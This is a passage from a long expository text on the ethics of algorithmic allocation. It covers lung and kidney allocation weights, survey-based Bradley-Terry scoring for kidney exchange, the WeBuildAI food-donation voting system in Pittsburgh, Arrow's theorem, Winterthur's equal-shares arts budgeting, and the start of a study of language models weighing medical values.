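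If the board moved five points from hard-to-match patients to placement, the order of the two invented candidates would reverse, and Walter would beat Rosa by 42 to 41.5.

HRSA has a serious argument. If procurement staff skip patients because a list is too hard to work through, the official weights no longer determine who gets the lungs, however carefully a committee chose them. But a rise in skipping that coincides with a policy may have other causes. Even if the policy caused the rise, the board still had to decide which patients should give up points to make placement easier.

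The change took effect in the spring under an emergency procedure, and the public could comment until 3 July 2026, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). At its March meeting, the board could not hold formal votes because it no longer had the patient and donor representatives that the law requires, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2026).

The same dispute has held up the other organs. According to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*, the kidney and pancreas committees published a concept paper in 2021 and got as far as requesting their first simulations. Their scores would include waiting time, which the lung score uses only to break ties. But HRSA's *A Year in Review* says the agency told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it has dealt with the skipping of patients. In December 2025, a working group was still defining what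 counts as an offer and when a kidney qualifies for faster placement. Lungs are therefore still the only organ with a composite score in 2026, and the 2014 compromise still shapes who gets a kidney.

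## Kidney exchange: learning moral priorities from survey answers

The American committees spent years arguing over how to weigh one patient's claim against another's. Some researchers have tried to get the weights from the public by asking people to choose between invented patients and fitting a formula to their answers. Kidney exchange is a good place to test this because the moral choice can be narrow.

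### Swaps and ties

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one, but their body would reject it. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors. Suppose Priya has type A blood and her husband has type B, while Sam has type B and his sister has type A. Neither donor can help their own patient, but Priya can receive a kidney from Sam's sister, and Sam can receive one from Priya's husband.

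Longer loops also work, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient. Surgeons have to carry out all the operations in a loop at the same time, because a donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit loops to between two and four pairs. Some also run chains, which start with a donor who asks for nothing in return. Each donor can give only one kidney, so loops and chains can't overlap. A large pool allows too many combinations for a person to check, so software searches for the one that produces the most transplants.

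Several combinations often tie for the most transplants. Suppose Tess, who has type B blood and a type A donor, joins the pool. Priya's husband can give a kidney to Sam or to Tess, and either way two people get transplants. A program that only counts transplants will choose between Sam and Tess arbitrarily. If Sam is 30 and Tess is 70, many people would think their ages should matter.

Exchanges can settle such ties by weighting each possible transplant, and in the United States a committee has set the weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, describe these weights as ad hoc and often opaque. The committee based them on factors including which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had once donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues wanted to see whether the public could supply the weights.

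### From two surveys to eight scores

The researchers ran two surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first survey, 100 people each named four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to.

| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people can control, such as diet and drinking | 53 | 5 |
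| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The researchers kept the top three. Age may owe some of its lead to the instructions, which mentioned it as an example.

The second survey gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people went through all 28 pairs in an average of seven minutes, choosing who should get the kidney each time.

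To turn these 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each kind of patient *i* a score *p*, and assumes that the probability of a respondent choosing *i* over *j* is:

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The software looks for the scores that best fit all the answers. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest at 1.

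| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

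For example, a respondent might have to choose between a 30-year-old who drank heavily and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, neither of whom has had cancer. The model's predicted probability that the respondent will choose the younger patient is 0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60 per cent.

That 60 per cent could mean that six people in ten firmly prefer the younger patient and the other four firmly prefer the older one, which would be a stakeholder disagreement. It could also mean that every respondent feels torn and leans slightly towards the younger patient. The model pools all the answers, so its scores would be the same in both cases.

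### Breaking ties with the scores

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool allows, treating all patients alike. Then, among the combinations that reach this number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. A patient with a high score can therefore be chosen over one patient with a low score, but not over two. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they had only asked people to choose between one patient and another, never between two patients and three.

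The researchers decided the most important question themselves by assuming that an exchange should always arrange as many transplants as possible. They left the public to choose among the options that remained.

The researchers also cautioned that the top patient's score, which is more than four times the next one's, shows how reliably respondents chose that patient, not that they thought saving the patient was four times as important. The size of the scores can matter in principle. Suppose that an exchange can help either the patients ranked first and last or the patients ranked second and third. Using the scores as weights, it would choose the first and last, whose total is 1.003 against 0.339. Evenly spaced weights falling from 1 to 0.993 keep the patients in the same order, but the exchange would then choose the second and third, by 1.997 to 1.993. When the researchers simulated an exchange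 with both sets of weights, though, each kind of patient did about as well under one set as under the other. The order of the eight patients mattered much more than the gaps between their weights.

### Who gained and who lost

Each simulation covered five years in which pairs joined and left the pool every day. Half of the planned transplants were assumed to fall through, since real ones often do. The algorithm matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores.

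Each kind of patient had about the same chance of being matched when the algorithm ignored the scores. When it used them to break ties, it matched the three highest-scoring kinds substantially more often and the three lowest-scoring kinds substantially less often. It matched 30-year-olds who rarely drank and had no cancer nearly twice as often as 70-year-olds who had drunk heavily and had cancer. Ties can be common enough that using scores to break them changes a patient's chances a great deal.

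Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Easier-to-match pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. A history of heavy drinking would therefore make little difference to a patient whose pair was easy to match, but could prevent a type O patient from getting a transplant. The survey questions did not mention blood type, so respondents did not choose this result.

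### When respondents disagree

Researchers were using similar methods for driverless cars at about the same time. The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, asked people what a car should do if it had to harm either its passengers or pedestrians, and varied who the passengers and pedestrians were. This was the worldwide survey that Savulescu drew on and Harris called useless. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used its data to build a voting system. Their software learned a model of each respondent's choices and combined the models' predictions, so it could produce an answer for a crash that no respondent had considered.

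Voting still selects one winner in each case, so the same kind of patient could lose every time, even if a large minority would have chosen them. In the kidney survey, a 60–40 split in favour of the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker means the younger patient wins every straightforward tie between the two.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) proposes drawing from the whole range of opinion instead. Freedman used the same survey answers to estimate how much weight people give to youth, light drinking and good health, and how much those weights vary between people. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated pool, the software draws a set of weights at random from the estimated distribution and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights do not represent the donor's own views and, as before, are used only to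 break ties.

The result is something like a weighted lottery. If 40 per cent of people favour the old light drinker, that patient should win a fair share of the ties instead of none. In the simulations, each kind of patient's chance of a transplant fell between its chance under the original algorithm, which was the same for every kind, and its chance under the fixed scores. The total number of transplants hardly changed.

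Freedman compared the methods by where each recipient ranked, from 1 to 8, according to the weights drawn for their donor. The median rank across simulations was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored the attributes. But this measure favors the sampling algorithm because it uses the same random weights that the algorithm is designed to satisfy. A fairer test would show respondents the results of all three methods and ask which they preferred.

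Sampling protects minority views, including bad ones, better than a fixed order does. It also makes the outcome harder to explain. Someone who loses under fixed scores can at least learn that most respondents would have chosen the other patient, whereas under sampling a patient could lose because the software happened to draw an opinion few people hold. Defenders of lotteries would not mind this, but they might ask why a patient's odds should depend on a survey at all.

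### Asking the same people again

All these methods assume that people's answers reveal what they value. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between kidney patients. Six of these choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. After the researchers excluded people who had answered too few questions, 19 participants remained in one study and 52 in another.

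When nearly everyone agreed on a patient, people hardly ever changed their answers. On the controversial choices they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, on average. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were completely consistent. One of its hardest choices was this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
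| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

Respondents chose Patient A in 52.9 per cent of their answers, but they gave their usual answer only 86 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues warn against reading much into such a narrow majority. Random changes in people's answers would partly cancel out in a much larger survey, but with 52 people the result would be doubtful even if everyone had answered consistently.

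They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. In the larger study, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent, so people seemed to agree with themselves only a little more than with other people. Some of the inconsistency comes from the modelling, since models of an artificial decision-maker that always followed the same rules agreed on only 89 per cent.

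Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the inconsistent answers. People took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, and they wavered most when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients about equally. Unfortunately, these close cases are also where researchers learn most about how a person trades one consideration against another.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent depending on the choice, and was higher when more considerations conflicted. Over the sessions, some people came to rely on fewer attributes, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher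 for the least stable people than for the most stable.

If someone's answers change, a designer has to decide which ones to follow. Someone who starts to rely on a single attribute may have worked out what matters most to them, or may be tired of answering questions. Later answers deserve more weight in the first case and less in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of language models, cites this research as evidence of "substantial diversity and instability" in individual responses.

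### The reasons behind the answers

The group had already interviewed 20 Americans about their reasons (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). The interviewers asked each person to imagine helping a hospital committee design its rules, then discussed which attributes mattered and presented three pairs of patients.

One pair was a version of the difficult case above, and 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One person chose B for the extra years of life. Two others chose A for different reasons, though a survey would have recorded the same answer for both. One thought the other considerations cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. The other reasoned that ten more years might mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

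Survey answers don't show people's reasons, and past drinking is the clearest example. Some people thought it mattered because a heavy drinker might not look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should bear some responsibility for their illness. If doctors found that past drinking had no effect on how long a transplanted kidney lasts, the first group would no longer have a reason to count it, but the second group still would. Freedman and colleagues' scores combine both groups' answers, so nobody can tell how much the scores should change.

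Many people's reasoning also did not fit a simple points formula. Some gave a lot of weight to having one child but none to having a second. A formula that gives *w* points per child can't reproduce this, because the second child adds as many points as the first. Others considered dependants only if they were young, or waiting time only when the patients were otherwise similar. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tries to model such habits more closely, and tests its approach partly on simulated people who follow rules from these interviews.

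Four of the 20 participants changed their minds as they talked. One first said that working hours should not count, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The sample is too small to show how common such changes are, but these cases suggest that some people would change their survey answers if asked to explain them.

Most participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and most also wanted people to keep substantial control. One participant liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math", so that nobody had to feel regret or guilt. That might relieve the doctor, but it would not reduce the loss to the patient who goes without a kidney.

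### Choices that people can't make

All of the surveys made people choose one patient or the other. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this can hide whether a person is indifferent or conflicted. They model a person as having several priorities, such as helping whoever gains most and helping whoever has waited longest. For each question, the model adds up the support for each patient separately. The person is indifferent if both totals are tiny, and in conflict if both are large and nearly equal.

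Suppose that a person counts as indifferent when the two totals add up to less than 0.1, and as being in conflict when they add up to more than that but differ by less than a fifth of their sum:

| Support for A | Support for B | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Indifferent |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | In conflict |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Prefers A |

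People in either of the first two states might answer a forced choice almost at random, so their answers would look alike. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities accurately. This helped even when the simulated people did not specify whether they were indifferent or torn. The result partly answers Wang's worry that few respondents could tell "incommensurable" from "equal" or "not sure", because a vague answer can still be useful. But a hospital could not learn from such an answer whether a choice was incommensurable.

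Their other criticism applies even to people who are never undecided. Some values concern a whole policy rather than any single choice. For example, a respondent might choose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old in every pair, but object to a rule that left most 70-year-olds without a transplant. No list of separate pairs can fully capture that view, because what the respondent wants in one case depends on what happens in the others. The people who answered Freedman and colleagues' survey never saw the simulated results, so they could not say whether the combined effect was harsher than they had intended.

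### Prejudice, screening and committees

Critics like Harris think such surveys record reactions and prejudices instead of reasons. Seven minutes for 28 life-and-death choices, or about 15 seconds each, doesn't suggest much reflection. But Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that slower answers were more stable, and the interviews show that people can give reasons for their choices. The bigger problem is that the survey doesn't record those reasons. A committee can ask someone who wants to penalise heavy drinkers whether the aim is to protect the kidney or to punish the patient, but a Bradley-Terry score doesn't distinguish between the two.

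Freedman and colleagues reply that researchers can screen the attributes first. They left race out of their patient descriptions, so it could not directly raise or lower a patient's score. They admit that subtler bias could remain, since an attribute that looks acceptable may be more common in one group than another.

Screening attributes by popular approval works best against prejudices that people recognise as prejudices, and does much less about views they openly endorse. Nor does approval make an attribute fair or lawful to use. Drinking passed easily, with 53 mentions in favour and 5 against. Criminal record also had more supporters than opponents, and the researchers dropped it only because few people had mentioned it. Age passed by the widest margin, yet American officials had objected on legal grounds when the kidney committee proposed matching donors and patients by age.

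The other reply is that committees have prejudices too. The Seattle committee's interest in churchgoing and net worth is a strong example. A survey at least asks everyone the same questions, and no forceful respondent can sway the others. But none of these studies compares the prejudice in the survey's scores with the prejudice in a committee's weights, so the Seattle case shows only that committees can be prejudiced.

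Committees can also notice claims that a survey leaves out. A 2015 proposal for the American exchange would have given weight to patients whose donor had already given a kidney in a swap that failed before they received one. Most people would probably agree that such a patient has a strong claim, but they can't express that view in a survey that compares patients only by age, drinking habits and cancer history.

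A survey therefore seems more useful as evidence for a committee than as a replacement for one. The American lung committee discussed the results of its public exercise before choosing its own weights. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers to help set the weights, and experts to explain facts such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

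## Food donations in Pittsburgh: stakeholders' models that vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and canteens and gives it to organisations such as food pantries, shelters and after-school programmes. When a donor calls, an employee called a dispatcher chooses a recipient, and a volunteer who signed up through the charity's app drives the food there. Each choice matters much less than who gets a kidney, and a pantry that misses one carload can get the next, but the choices add up. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and tended to pick whichever recipient was convenient or came to mind. As a result, 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a similar skew at a service that finds food banks for rejected truckloads, where one manager did the matching.

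The charity wanted to spread donations more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance equity (donations for recipients in greater need) against efficiency (short trips). Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient often is too. Sending food to poorer neighbourhoods can mean longer drives for volunteers and more work for the staff who recruit them.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people involved in food donations in Pittsburgh how the food should be allocated. The researchers built a separate model of each person's views and had the models vote on every donation, whereas Freedman and colleagues had pooled everyone's answers about kidney patients into one set of scores.

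### Twenty-three models

The participants came from four groups: three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers drew on interviews that Lee, Kim and Lizarondo published in 2017 to choose eight factors for the models, including travel time, the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation and the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood.

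In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. Software then fitted a points formula to that person's answers. The model assumes that a person's judgement of a recipient varies randomly around the recipient's score, so it can be fitted even when some answers are inconsistent.

In the second session, participants wrote their own points formula, deciding, for example, how many points to give for a high poverty rate. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the software could retrain their first models. In the third session, the researchers showed each participant both models without saying which was which, went through the cases where the models' choices differed, and asked which model better represented the participant's beliefs. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the model learned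 from their answers and five chose their own formula. The other eight left the study early, but their first models still voted.

The researchers also tested the models on 50 new choices per person. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83 per cent of the person's own choices, and the handwritten formulas 78 per cent. The learned models varied more, from 56 to 94 per cent. The sample is too small to show that learning works better in general, and many participants built their learned model last, when their views were more settled.

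Writing a formula also changed some people's views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing the rules that size should not count. One of the charity's employees emphasised travel time when choosing between recipients but income and poverty when writing rules. She kept the learned model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. A shelter director chose his formula, although it matched only 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model matched 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

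### One donation, three models, four recipients

Suppose that a supermarket offers a carload of bread, and four organisations could take it:

| Recipient | Minutes' drive | Poverty rate | Weeks since last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 5 | 10% | 3 |
| Shelter | 12 | 40% | 4 |
| Club | 20 | 35% | 6 |
| Kitchen | 25 | 30% | 8 |

Three models vote, and each gives one point for every minute the drive is under an hour. The dispatcher's model adds one point for each week since the last donation, and the volunteer's adds three. The third model belongs to the manager of a food bank that is not competing for the bread. It gives no points for waiting but adds two for each percentage point of the poverty rate.

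| Recipient | Dispatcher | Volunteer | Food bank manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 58 | 64 | 75 |
| Shelter | 52 | 60 | 128 |
| Club | 46 | 58 | 110 |
| Kitchen | 43 | 59 | 95 |

The *Borda count* combines the models using only the order in which each one ranks the recipients. With *m* recipients, a recipient gets *m* − *k* points from each model that ranks it in place *k*. Here, a model's top recipient gets three points, the next two, the third one, and the last none.

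| Recipient | Dispatcher | Volunteer | Food bank manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Shelter | 2 | 2 | 3 | **7** |
| Club | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The shelter gets the bread, although two of the three models rank the pantry higher. Someone who believes in majority rule could reasonably object. A defender of the Borda count would reply that no model ranks the shelter below second, while one ranks the pantry last.

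Using ranks also avoids the problem that arose in the moral parliament when one group of delegates tripled its scores. If the software added scores instead, the shelter would beat the pantry by 240 to 197. But if the dispatcher's model used a scale ten times as large, the pantry would win by 719 to 708.

In the real system, the dispatcher would see the 12 highest-ranked recipients, with their Borda scores, their average ranks in each stakeholder group and the factors on which they stood out. The dispatcher would make the final choice. Almost all the participants wanted to keep a person in this role. One employee said that a computer will never know that someone at a particular organisation "loves peaches".

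### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed between March and August 2018. They compared its top choices with the dispatchers' decisions.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
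| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index fell from 68 to 42, on a scale from 0 (every recipient gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one recipient gets them all). A random draw scored 32.

On these figures, the dispatchers' allocations were not on the Pareto frontier, because the charity could have reached poorer areas with shorter trips. It would still have to weigh equity against efficiency when choosing among the better policies, but much of the unfairness came from habit rather than a hard moral choice.

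The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or could not take the type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to deal with refusals and with volunteers who are not free. The test does not show that voting caused the improvement, because the researchers did not try a formula written by one manager, which might have done as well.

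### Fairness, trust and live use

All the participants interviewed said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and made them trust it and the charity more. Eight were reassured to find that others shared their guiding principles, since every group's average model favoured short trips and recipients in greater need. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about driving time, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as driving time.

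One volunteer trusted the charity less after discovering that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to fresh food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because people had built it together. Opening up a system can expose disagreements that people didn't know about, and her reaction seems as reasonable as the others' relief.

These interviews are modest evidence about trust, because the participants had volunteered and many had spent months working with the researchers who interviewed them. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The interviews did not include recipients who had not taken part and had lost donations under the new ranking.

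The researchers connected the algorithm to the charity's software and showed it to participants on a laptop, but they left field deployment as their next step. *Social Choice and AI* (2026), a lecture by study co-author Ariel Procaccia, still takes its results from the 2019 paper.

Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue have since used a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* quotes a user who credits it with spreading donations to newer or underserved organisations. The charity had hoped for this in 2019, but it is not evidence that stakeholders' models vote on the suggestions. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* stresses that its technology is meant to support staff judgement, not replace it.

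### Arrow's theorem

The shelter won the bread because the researchers had chosen the Borda count, and the pantry could have won under a different voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no ranked voting rule is perfect.

The difficulty already appears with three voters. Suppose that three doctors have to rank the ventilator patients from earlier, and each follows one principle:

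| Doctor's principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | Agnes | Bilal | Chloe |
| Most life-years | Bilal | Chloe | Agnes |
| Sickest first | Chloe | Agnes | Bilal |

Two of the three doctors prefer Agnes to Bilal, two prefer Bilal to Chloe, and two prefer Chloe to Agnes. Each doctor's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever gets the ventilator, most of the doctors would rather have given it to someone else.

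Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings into a single group ranking, which may contain ties but not circles. When there are at least two voters and three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a ranking whatever rankings the voters submit.
- *The Pareto condition*: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
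- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single voter whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Majority voting between pairs fails the first condition because some sets of rankings, such as the doctors', produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, though here it is a tie, with three points for each of the three patients. It also meets the Pareto condition and has no dictator, so it must violate the independence condition.

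In the bread donation example, suppose new census figures show that the poverty rate has fallen from 35 to 10 per cent around the club and from 30 to 5 per cent around the kitchen. Only the food bank manager's model uses poverty. Its scores for the club and the kitchen fall to 60 and 45, so both now rank below the pantry, which moves from last to second. The pantry's Borda total rises from 6 to 8, while the shelter's stays at 7. The bread now goes to the pantry, although nothing has changed at the pantry or the shelter and every model still ranks those two in the same order.

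This resembles a complaint about the Seattle committee, where a patient's fate depended on who else was on the list that week. A partial defence of the Borda count is that the gap between two rankings gives some indication of strength of preference. The manager's model ranked the club and the kitchen between the shelter and the pantry, which suggested a strong preference for the shelter over the pantry. But the gap also depends on which other organisations are open that day, so it is a crude measure.

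### What the theorem means for machines

Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that combines rankings, whether a committee or a neural network carries it out. Researchers have trained networks to find new voting rules, and such a rule might break the theorem's conditions less often than the Borda count on realistic votes, but more computing power can't produce a rule that always satisfies all of them.

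The theorem also applies to a single decision-maker with several values. A doctor who accepts all three principles in the table and gives each one a vote ends up in the same circle as the three doctors. A conflict between one person's values can therefore have the same structure as a disagreement between stakeholders.

The theorem does not show that group decisions are meaningless or that all voting rules are equally bad. Majority preferences form a circle only when people disagree in particular ways. They will not if an odd number of people differ only about how far volunteers should drive, and each likes an option less the further it is from their preferred distance. The theorem also does not cover rules that add up scores instead of combining rankings, although those rules still need a common scale.

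It doesn't support machine authority either. A system that always imposed its own ranking, whatever people preferred, would be consistent, but it would fail the Pareto condition whenever everyone disagreed with that ranking.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose judging deployed AI systems in these terms. They treat a system as a *social choice function*, which is a rule that takes people's preferences and selects an outcome. In their notation, a system *f* receives a task *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of *n* stakeholders, and produces an outcome *Y*:

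*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

For the food algorithm, *X* is the donation with its list of possible recipients, the *P*s are the stakeholders' models, and *Y* is the recommended recipient. Many current AI systems leave out the *P*s. Bachmann and colleagues suggest this may be more extreme than a dictatorship, since not even one stakeholder's preferences count.

Complex systems rarely satisfy a condition perfectly, so the researchers suggest measuring how often a system breaks it. One of their tests is whether a stakeholder can ever get a worse outcome by taking part than by staying away. The Borda count passes this test because voters always give more points to the options they prefer. Another test compares the outcome when the system uses everyone's preferences with the outcome when it ignores them. If everyone prefers the second outcome, consulting them has made things worse. Bachmann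 and colleagues do not test their conceptual framework on a real system.

They also recommend checking whether a system disregards the same group over a long series of decisions. This check suits food donations well because recipients can take turns, unlike patients who need the same ventilator. A charity can send today's bread to the pantry and tomorrow's to the shelter, and a model that gives points for weeks without a donation already partly accounts for whose turn it is.

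### Who votes, and with how many votes

In Pittsburgh, Lee and colleagues asked participants how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that the groups should have different amounts of influence. The researchers averaged the answers and divided each group's votes evenly among its members' models, which gives these results:

| Group | Models | Share if every model had one vote | Share adopted | Votes per model, out of 100 |
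|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

A staff member's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's and eight times as much as a donor's, and even donors gave themselves little weight. Participants reasoned that staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further role once the food left the building.

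These weights can determine who gets the food. If the dispatcher's model has 46 votes in the original bread donation, the volunteer's 19 and the food bank manager's 24, the shelter wins by 202 points to 195. If two votes move from the manager's model to the dispatcher's, the pantry wins by 201 to 200.

Staff know how the operation works, which is a good reason to give them a say about what is practical, but a weaker reason to give them almost half the say on how much poverty should matter. Their models gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to other factors, so giving staff 46 per cent of the vote favoured a particular answer to the question the vote was meant to settle. Bachmann and colleagues do not count the organisation that controls a system as a stakeholder, because it already decides how the system works. They doubt that everyone should always have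 an equal vote, since a system may affect some people much more than others, but they want the voting weights to be decided democratically.

In Pittsburgh, the weights were a plain average of the participants' answers, so every participant had an equal say in setting them. But somebody still had to choose that rule, and decide whom it applied to, before any voting could start.

The pantry clients who eat the food were not among the participants. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how food reaches their pantry, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. Clients know what it is like to depend on a pantry that seldom gets a delivery, even if they may not know much about dispatching. The researchers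 planned to include them in a later version.

### Komitee Equal Shares

A vote on each donation can leave the same minority losing every time. In 2025, a cultural foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, used a different kind of rule to allocate arts funding. Yang and Scheurer (2025) describe in *Komitee Equal Shares* how 38 residents divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of 121 proposed projects. Yang and Scheurer helped to design or run the process, so their account is not independent.

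The basic idea is to give every voter an equal share of the budget to spend. Suppose ten people have 10,000 francs in total, and every project costs 1,000. Six people want concerts and four want museum nights. If the projects with the most votes win until the money runs out, ten concerts could take the whole budget. With equal shares, each person has 1,000 francs, so the majority spends all its money on six concerts and the minority still has enough for four museum nights.

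The residents chose their values before they considered any projects. They agreed on eight aims and weighted them by distributing points online, from 19 per cent for curiosity and learning down to 6 per cent for tradition and history. They also voted on how much of the budget should follow these shared aims and how much should follow individual votes. Their preferred shares for the aims ranged from 20 to 80 per cent and averaged 49.5, so they settled on half. Small groups of residents then discussed the projects and directed each aim's budget. The budget for curiosity and learning was about 36,000 francs, while each resident had about 5,000.

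A project received funding only if its supporters could jointly afford it. A puppet theatre that toured by bicycle got 14,893 francs because 17 residents voted for it and the groups also supported it. Neither would have been enough alone. The software produced a receipt for each project showing who had paid for it. In Pittsburgh the explanations were designed mainly for the dispatcher, but a receipt could also help an unsuccessful applicant see where the money went.

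Yang and Scheurer compared the 43 chosen projects with a selection based only on the most votes. Counting only individual votes would have funded 35 projects, and counting only the groups' points would have funded 33. The 43 projects also scored higher on the eight aims, but this seems to follow largely from funding more and smaller projects, since each one could add to the score.

Of the 32 residents who answered a survey afterwards, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part. About a third said the algorithm had affected how they voted. One stopped giving individual votes to favourite projects, and another skipped those that the groups had already backed strongly. Lee and colleagues had argued that such tactics would hardly be possible in Pittsburgh, because each model votes on many donations that its owner can't foresee. In Winterthur, residents saw the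 groups' results before casting their own votes, which made tactics much easier. Several residents also said they did not fully understand how the algorithm worked, although some of them trusted it anyway.

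## Language models asked to choose between patients and between values

In Pittsburgh and Winterthur, anyone could look up the number that set how much poverty or tradition counted, but language models have no such number. Developers train a model on large amounts of text and then on feedback about its answers, and nobody enters a weight for age against waiting time at any stage. Some developers publish general principles. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to weigh autonomy, protection from harm, wellbeing and equal treatment, but it doesn't specify how much each counts against the others. If a hospital asked a model to choose between two patients, researchers could only infer the model's ranking of values from its choices, as Stewart and colleagues did for the old lung rules.

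### Fifty dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between values in 50 medical dilemmas. Their instrument, VALUEPRISM, uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). In medical ethics, these values are unranked by design.

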